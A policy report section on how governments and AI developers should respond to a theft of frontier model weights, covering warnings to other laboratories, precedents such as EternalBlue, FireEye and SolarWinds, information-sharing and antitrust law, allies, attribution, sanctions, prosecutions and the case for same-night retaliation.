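
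A laboratory with well-organised logs can search them in minutes for an address linked to the theft. If it finds a match, it may be able to stop a second theft that is still under way, and investigators get a second set of records. If there is no match, the warning has only taken up a few people's evening. There are few enough frontier developers for one official to phone them all within an hour, so a duty officer should be able to make these calls on the first credible report.

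The caller should also ask each laboratory not to contact the thief's server or start resetting passwords before talking to investigators. Otherwise one laboratory's clean-up could alert a thief whom another laboratory is still watching.

### EternalBlue: a patch before the leak

The NSA once had to warn Microsoft about a flaw that one of the agency's own stolen tools exploited. The tool, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers through the software they use to share files, and the NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The NSA has never said when it warned Microsoft, so outsiders can't tell how long it waited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May somebody released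 WannaCry, a worm that used it to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding a ransom.

Microsoft had released the patch 31 days before EternalBlue became public, and computers that had installed it were safe from the tool. Without the NSA's warning, Microsoft might not have started work on the patch until criminals could get the tool.

The warning did not protect people who did not install the patch. Europol estimated that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts, although the health service's IT body had told them on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch came out, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same flaw. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords, so it reached some patched computers.

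The NSA's warning to one company achieved a lot because the NSA knew exactly which flaw to report and the company could write a fix for everyone. After a weight theft, officials would know only that the thief has a model that can find flaws, many of them still undiscovered.

### FireEye: countermeasures for stolen tools

In late 2020 the American security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered a new phone to log in as one of its employees. On 8 December it announced that a state-backed attacker had stolen the hacking tools it used to test customers' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognise the tools, and listed 16 known flaws that customers should patch first.

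On 13 December FireEye revealed that the thief had got in through SolarWinds software updates. That night CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected product by noon the next day.

Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the stolen tools. The countermeasures may have made them useless, or the thief may never have planned to use them. The patching advice probably accomplished less in the short run, since the security company Qualys found more than seven million unpatched instances of the flaws it covered on its customers' computers.

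FireEye's countermeasures helped other organizations detect the stolen tools but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which was different software. For five days, other victims of the backdoor didn't know that the same thief might be in their own networks. FireEye can hardly be blamed for this, because it was still investigating. A laboratory whose weights have been stolen should likewise send a first warning with what it knows, and phone again when it learns how the thief got in.

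FireEye's remedy of publishing detection rules for its stolen hacking tools would not work well for stolen model weights. A hacking tool leaves much the same traces each time it is used, so a rule can catch it, but a stolen model can write new code for every target.

### Who would pass the warning on

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes the main existing channel between laboratories, a voluntary agreement among members of this industry body to share information about frontier AI threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. Members may share details of suspected attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators, which is most of what another laboratory would need after a theft.

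Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists the Frontier Model Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum does not include SpaceXAI or any startup. It plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, but for now a government that relied on it to pass on a warning would still have to phone several developers separately.

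The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Similar centres already pass threat information between companies in industries such as water, finance and healthcare. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a CISA official, said the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres should carry AI warnings. That seems sensible for an emergency, since they already have members and know whom to call.

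*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House set up in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, connects AI developers with operators of essential services. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has also been sending fewer alerts. Michael Daniel, who heads an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, attributes this to staff and budget cuts. The government may therefore find it harder to warn thousands of hospitals than a few laboratories.

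There are several plans for a better system. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report recommending that CISA lead protection of a new AI sector. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, would instead have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect warnings from spies and AI testers and send them to the agencies that defend networks. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Any of these could work, but until one exists, officials will have to phone each laboratory directly.

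### Why company lawyers hesitate

The victim firm could usually warn its rivals fastest by phoning them itself, but its lawyers may object. A warning could expose the firm to lawsuits, for example from a business it wrongly identifies as the source of an attack. Lawyers also tend to be nervous about private talks between competitors, because antitrust law restricts agreements between them. According to Lawfare, companies in almost every sector raised similar concerns about sharing information about cyber threats before 2015, and the perceived risk stopped many of them from doing so, whether or not it was real.

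The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over cyber threat indicators or defensive measures they share under the act, and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. Companies also face no liability for deciding not to share, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Congress Authorizes Cybersecurity Information Sharing And Other Cybersecurity Measures*.

These protections lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks and utilities want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, November 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't allow a long renewal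 without a provision against government pressure on social media companies (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Another lapse probably wouldn't stop companies that already share. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Many AI developers are new to this kind of sharing, and a firm could easily lose a night while its lawyer checks whether the act is still in force.

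The 2015 act covers the sort of information a company would share after hackers steal its weights, such as a staging server's address or a malware signature. It is less clear whether the act covers a recruiter's name, because it is meant to keep companies from passing on personal information. Supporters of a new law say the 2015 act doesn't protect AI threat-sharing, which is a reasonable worry for distillation, since that may look like ordinary customers asking questions.

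Antitrust worries have limited what laboratories discuss with each other. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and that getting an opinion from either agency often takes months.

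In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to settle the question. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith and exclusively to deal with a listed security risk. The text mentions the copying of model weights. Companies could send a warning without first notifying the government, but would have to notify it before jointly delaying a model. A company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith, so a careful lawyer might still want a written record of each call. One supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

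The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' broader request for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A government can reasonably worry that rivals would use such a deal to protect their market, but that is a poor reason to stop one security team from warning another about an intruder. Congress could pass the information-sharing part of the bill separately.

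The antitrust agencies could act sooner. In April 2014, 20 months before the 2015 act became law, they announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. A similar statement about AI would help, though it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. On the night of a theft, the simplest solution is for the FBI to call the other laboratories, because a warning from an FBI agent does not create an agreement between competitors.

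### How much patching a warning can buy

When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, it gave a set of trusted partners early access so that they could find and fix flaws before other people had a model that could exploit them. OpenAI later did something similar with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that openly available models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Early access gives defenders roughly that long to prepare, if nobody steals the model.

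A theft could reduce those months to days, because a state with its own chips might have the model running within a day or two. As an invented example, suppose operators patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share of machines patched after t days is then 1 − 0.5^(t/30).

| Time between warning and attack | Share of vulnerable machines patched |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 4.5% |
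| 1 week | 15% |
| 59 days, the gap between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry | 74% |
| 4 months | 94% |
| 7 months | 99% |

The last two figures are probably too optimistic, because some hospital equipment runs software that nobody updates any more. Even so, a warning sent after the theft leads to much less patching than early access that began months before it. If 100,000 machines were vulnerable and the attack came two days after the theft, sending the warning one day late would leave about 2,200 more unpatched. That matters, but far less than losing a whole model because nobody cut a link.

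Operators can take some steps faster than they can patch, such as disconnecting equipment that doesn't need to be online, switching off old services, checking that their backups work and adding night staff. In January 2017, two months before the EternalBlue patch, the government's computer emergency team advised organisations to disable the oldest version of Windows file sharing and block such traffic at the edge of their networks. The advice gave no details of the flaw, but organisations that followed it were much harder to attack. After a weight theft, a list of specific steps like these would help a small hospital more than a description of the model.

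Defenders also have one advantage they lacked in 2017. The victim firm still has the model, and probably far more chips to run it on than the thief. It could use the model to search widely used software for the flaws the thief is likely to find. But the thief needs only one good flaw that defenders have missed, and software makers need time to write and test each fix. Rosen and Covino argue that early access helps defenders only when it comes with information-sharing that gets flaws patched in time.

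Opening the model to more defenders after a theft is therefore worth considering, and the clearinghouse could help choose what to examine first. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, already directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But every new user adds to the risk of a leak. Outsiders, for example, got access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day it was announced. Officials should start with the companies that make the most widely used software, because one fix from them can protect millions of machines.

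### What allies can do

The first foreign government to call is the one with the staging server on its territory. Its police can find the hosting company and support the formal request to preserve data. If the server holds the only stolen copy, a call that evening could help more than anything else an ally does.

There may be several such countries. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes an April advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies about Chinese hackers' use of covert networks. The networks consist mainly of hijacked home and small-office routers and other internet-connected devices, and hackers use them to move stolen data as well as to break in. One such network, which the United States disrupted in 2024, had compromised more than 200,000 devices over its lifetime.

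A home router can relay part of a frontier model, though it can't store one. If a thief split a 2-terabyte file between 100 routers that could each send 20 megabits per second, the file would pass through in about 2.2 hours, provided the victim's own link was fast enough. Investigators would then have 100 addresses, perhaps in a dozen countries, most of them belonging to families who didn't know their routers had been used. Allies could help find where the thief reassembled the file, but only if they received the addresses while network operators still had the traffic records.

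Allied countries in Europe or Asia may also host legitimate copies of the model, because developers often serve foreign customers from data centres near those customers. If the thief exploited a flaw in the software that runs the model, the machines there probably have it too. The developer or its cloud provider should warn the staff at those sites directly. The host government can help by guarding the building or checking whether its intelligence service has noticed anyone taking an interest in the site.

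The natural intelligence partners to warn first are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Their agencies already share secrets every day and might recognise the thief's methods or see the stolen data moving.

NATO is less useful in the first hours. Any member can ask for consultations under Article 4 of its treaty, which would help the allies agree on a common position and prepare for attacks. But NATO has 32 members, so secrets are harder to keep, and it leaves out important partners such as Japan and South Korea.

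An international network of AI institutes, formed in 2024, could explain what the stolen model can do. Rosen and Covino recommend closer information-sharing and joint testing between the American and British institutes. If the British institute had already tested the stolen model, it could brief ministers in London without waiting for Washington. The institutes study models and don't investigate thefts, so the government can wait until the next working day to contact most of them.

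American export rules could hinder efforts to help allied defenders. The government imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. Similar controls after a theft could keep allied hospitals and software makers from using the stolen model while the thief used it freely.

### A direct line to the suspected state

The government may also want to talk to the state it suspects, because that state could misread the American response. If American agencies put their cyber forces on alert and start examining servers in several countries, a foreign government might think they are preparing an attack, especially if it had nothing to do with the theft.

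The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a secure phone line between senior cyber officials and to send written messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used to reduce nuclear risks. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the written channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The United States and China agreed on a cyber hotline in 2015.

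A hotline helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A formal protest is even less likely to calm things down. When the United States complained to Beijing about distillation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", as Uren reports.

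If the suspected state is innocent, calling to tell it about the theft would reveal to a rival that frontier weights may be for sale. The caller should therefore explain what the United States is doing but not what it has lost. For example, the caller could say that the United States is disconnecting certain servers as part of a criminal investigation and that its alert is defensive. The call can wait until the United States is about to do something the other side will notice.

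### Keeping the warning from doing harm

A warning can leak to the thief. Microsoft gives selected security companies advance details of software flaws so that they can protect customers, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm from the programme for leaking attack code. The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a warning, one sent to five laboratories would leak about 5% of the time and one sent to 300 hospitals about 95% of the time. The 1% is an invented figure, but it illustrates why hospitals, which don't need the thief's server address, shouldn't receive it.

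Once the thief has published the weights or offered them for sale, officials can warn people widely. Secrecy stops being useful at that point because the thief knows that the theft is no longer a secret.

Intelligence agencies also worry about exposing their sources. If the NSA discovered the theft by reading the thief's messages, passing on a server address could reveal that it can read them. Agencies often write a second version of a report that leaves out the source. Investigators can also look for the same address in the victim's logs and, if they find it there, share it as the company's own discovery. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends both classified and unclassified channels to AI developers. The classified channel requires somebody at each laboratory who has a security clearance and can reach a secure phone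 at any hour. If a laboratory has no such person, the agency should send the unclassified version immediately rather than wait until it can brief the company fully.

Fear of public panic is a weaker reason for silence. Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare. People are more likely to ignore the warning, as many hospital trusts did before WannaCry. Telling operators why they should patch might persuade some to hurry, but EternalBlue had been public for four weeks when WannaCry struck, and many still hadn't patched. Giving them a deadline and the phone number of someone who can help would probably do more. Officials can wait to warn the general public until they have something useful for people to do.

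The victim firm has the most to lose, because the news could drive away customers and investors. FireEye's shares fell by about 13% the day after its announcement, though within two weeks they were trading above their earlier price. A company that expects the government to tell its competitors everything also has a reason not to report the theft. Officials can reduce this fear by waiting to release the victim's name. Another laboratory can search for a network address without knowing which firm was robbed, and only its security staff need to see the warning.

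This protection won't last long. With so few frontier developers, the others may guess the victim by asking around, and a listed company may soon have to tell its investors. Delayed naming still gives the firm a few days to prepare, and it keeps the first conversation on what to look for. Officials could divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What to tell it first | What to hold back at first |
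|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories | The thief's addresses and methods, any shared supplier, how a recruiter made contact | The victim's name and which model the thief took |
| Maker of the flawed software | The exact flaw and whether the thief is using it | The victim's name |
| Hospitals, banks and utilities | What to patch or disconnect, and by when | The thief's addresses and details of the theft |
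| Country with the staging server | The address, the transfer times and what to preserve | How intelligence agencies found it |
| Other close allies | What the stolen model can do, and any risk to copies they host | Details of the trace |

Some recipients will need more detail. For example, a laboratory that uses the victim's model in its own security work has to know which model was stolen. One named official should be able to release the extra details the same night, without revisiting the decision about who may know of the theft.

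## Attribution, sanctions, prosecution and retaliation

Officials can send all of those warnings without knowing who the thief is. They need to identify the thief before they can accuse, punish or attack anybody, and a mistake would hurt the wrong person or country. Most of those actions can wait, but a few can't, such as arresting a suspect who is about to board a plane.

### From a machine to a government

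Investigators first identify the computers used to take the data, then the people who operated them, then the organisation those people worked for. Finally, they determine whether a government gave the order. Tracing usually identifies only the computers.

In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American spy agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. It lists five kinds of evidence: the intruder's habits, the servers they used, their malicious software, their apparent aims, and reports from outsiders such as security companies. Any of these can mislead. Hackers sell and steal each other's software, rent servers in other countries, and can work at night to look as if they live in a different time zone. Aims are an especially weak clue after a weight theft. A thief who ignored the payroll files and went straight for the weights probably wasn't looking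 for a quick ransom, but that still leaves many suspects.

Evidence of who ordered the theft often comes from spying on the suspect, for example by intercepting a message. The government can seldom publish this evidence, and can rarely collect it in time unless it had access to the suspect's networks before the theft.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose investigators initially think a state is as likely to have stolen the weights as not. They find three clues, each four times as likely to appear if that state is guilty as if it is innocent. If the clues are independent, the odds of guilt are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if another country has hijacked the suspect's server and found its software there, all three clues may have the same cause. In that case they should count as one clue, and the odds are 4 to 1, which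 leaves a one-in-five chance of blaming the wrong country.

### When the first guess is wrong

In October 2019 the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that Turla, a group they linked to Russia, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers and used them for its own spying. Victims who found the intrusion would have had good reason to blame Iran.

Hackers can also plant false clues. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a program later named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the organisers' computers. A hidden record of the tools used to build the program matched North Korean malware exactly. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record didn't fit the rest of the program, so somebody had copied it in. In October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

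Sometimes timing misleads people even though no one planned it. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who was coaching them. More recently, anyone who blamed a foreign government for the Hugging Face break-in in its first week would also have been wrong, because the agents came from OpenAI.

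After a weight theft, many American officials would suspect China first. They may well be right, but they would suspect China even if the thief were Russia, a ransomware gang or a rival company. Intruders who use AI agents could be harder still to identify, because agents can run at any hour and people in many countries can use the same model.

A wrong guess about who stole the weights does little harm if officials use it only to decide which foreign networks to examine first. They can act on several guesses at once, and someone on the team should be assigned to argue that one of the other suspects did it. A public accusation needs much better evidence.

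### How long governments have taken

The table shows the time from the day an attack happened or became public to the day the FBI, White House, Treasury or Justice Department announced each step.

| Attack | Counting from | US government blames a state | US sanctions | US charges made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 25 days (North Korea) | 39 days | 3 years 9 months |
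| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 7 months (North Korea) | 16 months | 16 months |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 23 days ("likely Russian"), 4 months (Russia's foreign intelligence service) | 4 months | None announced |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021 | 4½ months (China's Ministry of State Security) | None announced for this attack | 4 years 4 months |

The FBI quickly attributed the Sony hack to North Korea, for reasons that might not apply to a weight theft. It recognised software and servers from earlier North Korean attacks, and its director, James Comey, later said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide IP addresses that only North Korea used. The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years. Even so, several security specialists publicly disputed the accusation because the FBI had released so little evidence. The accusation was right,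 but the government took almost four years to lay out its case in public. In 2018 prosecutors published a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, that traced the email accounts behind the attack in detail.

The Exchange attack used flaws in Microsoft's email server software to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft blamed a group operating from China on the day it announced the flaws. The US government did not assign blame until 19 July 2021, when Britain, the European Union, NATO, Japan and others also made statements. Some allies were more cautious. The EU said the hacking had come from Chinese territory but did not say the Chinese government had ordered it.

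The EU is usually slower to punish, because all its member governments have to agree on sanctions. It sanctioned a North Korean company over WannaCry in July 2020, more than three years after the attack.

A quicker accusation would not have recovered anyone's data in these cases. The urgent work after the Exchange attack was patching servers and removing the hidden access the intruders had left behind. Neither task required knowing which ministry the intruders worked for. In April 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove the hidden access from hundreds of American computers, three months before the government publicly blamed China.

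### Sanctions that fit a weight theft

The Commerce Department's Entity List is probably the easiest sanction to justify. Companies need a licence to send American technology to anyone on the list, and the department usually refuses. The legal test, quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted or might act against US security or foreign policy interests. The department listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

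The list has gaps. Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Chinese developers have also rented chips in other countries and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.

Treasury sanctions go further by freezing the target's property in the United States and barring Americans from doing business with it. Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, lets the Treasury impose them for cyber-enabled theft. The order might cover distillation, according to Just Security. Weight theft is a much clearer case. The order also covers a foreign company that knowingly uses trade secrets someone else stole by computer. Threatening such companies could matter more than punishing the thief. A spy service doesn't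 need an American bank account, but a large technology company deciding whether to run a stolen model has customers, investors and suppliers to lose. It may not make that decision for weeks, so the threat of sanctions can still deter it after the theft.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens national security. Just Security advises against using the act as the first response to distillation, because courts have not settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Weights that a company has kept secret almost certainly qualify. In February 2026 the government used the act for the first time, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor. The seller, Peter Williams, was a manager at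 the contractor and had pleaded guilty four months earlier.

Finally, the president could declare a new emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and write sanctions specifically for stolen AI. Just Security recommends this as the second of three steps against distillation, after the Entity List and before freezing the assets of whole laboratories. An intermediate order could, for example, forbid American cloud companies from renting training chips to a listed laboratory. The article argues that starting with the harshest sanctions would invite retaliation and leave the government with no stronger threat to make. China's most powerful response would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, especially heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to separate.

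The strategy also depends on offering to lift the sanctions if the target changes its behaviour, which is harder to arrange after a weight theft than for distillation. A distilling laboratory can close its fraudulent accounts and American companies can check whether the traffic stops, but a thief can't prove that it has deleted a stolen model. The government would have to ask for something it could observe, such as not publishing the weights or not selling access to the model.

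### Charges, and what prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act creates two offences that cover the theft of model weights. Stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit carries up to 15 years in prison, and stealing them for someone's commercial advantage carries up to 10. The commercial offence is easier to prove because prosecutors don't have to connect the thief to a government. For either offence, they must show that the company took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, so careless security could weaken the case.

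The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is easier to use against an outside hacker than against an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not exceed authorised access under the Act merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An engineer with permission to read the weights who copies them for a foreign company may therefore be guilty of trade secret theft but not of violating the Act.

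| Tool | What the government must show | What a month's delay usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the target acts against US security or foreign policy interests | Any chips or software delivered in the meantime |
| Treasury sanctions under Order 13694 | Reason to believe the target stole secrets by computer or knowingly used them | Any money the target moves out of reach |
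| Sanctions under the 2022 act | A knowing, significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the United States | Much the same |
| Economic espionage or hacking charge | Every element of the crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Little, unless the suspect leaves or evidence disappears |
| Arrest | Probable cause | Possibly the suspect |

Prosecutors normally have five years to bring these charges. Getting custody of the defendant is usually harder than meeting that deadline, because China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens.

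A delay in sanctions could matter if a shipment of chips is on its way to the suspected buyer. The Commerce Department can stop the shipment without finishing an Entity List case. It can write to an individual exporter to say that a particular sale now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. It can also issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days, if it has evidence that somebody is about to break the export rules. Either step gives officials time to find out whether they have the right company.

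### Arresting a suspect who is about to leave

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres into a personal account in May 2022. The FBI searched Ding's home and took electronic devices on 6 January 2024. According to the indictment, Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day. Prosecutors announced charges that March, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. If Google had called the FBI two days later, Ding might have left before the search. Even so, the search came about 20 months after the copying began, much too late to stop it.

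Agents didn't need a warrant to arrest Xiaolang Zhang at an American airport, but they would need one to have another country arrest a suspect who had already taken off. A prosecutor can apply for it with a short criminal complaint. The United States can then ask a country where the suspect will land to hold them while it prepares a full extradition request. If the flight goes directly to Beijing, agents would have to make the arrest before it leaves.

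On 1 December 2018, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, while she was between flights at Vancouver airport. A judge had issued the warrant the day before. US prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business with Iran. Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, whom it held until September 2021. Officials considering a similar request may have only hours to decide, but they should at least warn the country they ask that its citizens could be detained.

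An early arrest also means that federal prosecutors generally have to obtain an indictment within 30 days, so they might have to show their evidence before investigators know where the weights went. The arrest would alert any accomplices too. If the suspect has no plans to travel and is under close watch, the FBI might learn more by waiting. It should still prepare the complaint on the first night and watch for any ticket booked in the suspect's name.

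Waiting works better when the suspect is already abroad. Prosecutors can obtain a secret indictment and wait for the suspect to visit a friendlier country. Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to steal aircraft engine designs, in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, one of two men charged over the Exchange attack, at an airport in Milan. A public accusation in the first week would have given both Yanjun Xu and Xu Zewei a reason to stay home.

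### Nineteen months from suspicion to an official list

The US response to distillation is the most recent test of how fast the government can accuse and punish Chinese AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because nobody took any weights, but a weight theft would probably involve the same suspects, agencies and trade relationship.

As early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Thirteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their own accounts of the distillation campaigns.

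Washington then moved fairly quickly for about ten weeks. The Next Web reported that a member of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the rest of that month's events. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The next day, Kratsios's White House memorandum blamed "foreign entities principally based in China" and promised to explore ways to hold them accountable. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

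Diplomatic concerns then held up sanctions. President Trump was due in Beijing in May, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

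The accusations became more specific over the summer. On 22 July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had secretly used Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September, according to *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (WaterISAC, 2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It came more than 19 months after Sacks's remark, about seven months after the companies' disclosures and four and a half months after the White House memorandum.

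The advisory was much more detailed than the memorandum. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory said that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. It also said Beijing had tacitly encouraged the practice but not directed it. That distinction would matter after a weight theft because it affects whether the government should punish a company or a state.

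The government has been slower to impose punishments than to assign blame. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the attackers, and would then allow but not require sanctions. Just Security defends that discretion on the grounds that a president who must impose a sanction can't offer to withhold it in exchange for better behaviour.

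Another bill, introduced on 1 October, would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would ban the Pentagon from using them. On 22 October *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance for companies. On 20 November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China was still recommending that the government "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

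The measure with the most immediate effect is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued in November to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting the chips remotely. The rule, which does not mention distillation, took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for the advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

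The rule and the American developers' own defences appear to have had more effect than the accusations. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that it had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the companies said that such safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad.

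Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs months after the theft. Delay may therefore do less harm than it did with distillation, where the Chinese companies kept collecting answers while officials deliberated. But a sanction is unlikely within days, even with good evidence, if the president is about to meet the suspected country's leader.

### The case for striking back the same night

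White House officials may propose attacking the thief's computers within hours of the theft. The stolen copy could be on a single machine for only a few hours before the thief duplicates it or moves it to computers with no outside connection, and after that the chance to destroy it would be gone. If American hackers wiped the machine in time, they would undo the theft, which no sanction or prosecution could do.

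The plan depends on four things being true together:

1. The government knows who the culprit is.
2. It knows where the copy is.
3. It can reach the computer.
4. No other complete copy exists.

Even if officials were 80% confident of each condition, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be 0.8^4, or 41%. Their actual confidence would probably be lower. Investigators also become surer of the culprit as they collect evidence, but the chance that the thief has made no second copy falls by the hour.

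The thief's identity matters less if the aim is only to wipe a known staging server. Officials could want the stolen weights deleted without knowing whether the thief works for China or a gang. But they would need to know who owns the server and which country it is in. If it is in a friendly country, the police there can seize it, which also saves the evidence. If the country won't help, American hackers must already have a way in, because finding one could take weeks. Sabotage is therefore the best option in only a small number of cases.

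In 2016, US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's propaganda operation, which used servers in several countries, including some American allies. Officials argued over whether to tell those countries first. The attack deleted files and locked people out of their accounts, but American officials told the New York Times that much of the disruption was temporary because the group restored its material or moved it to new servers. A thief with a spare copy of the weights could also restore them or move them to new servers.

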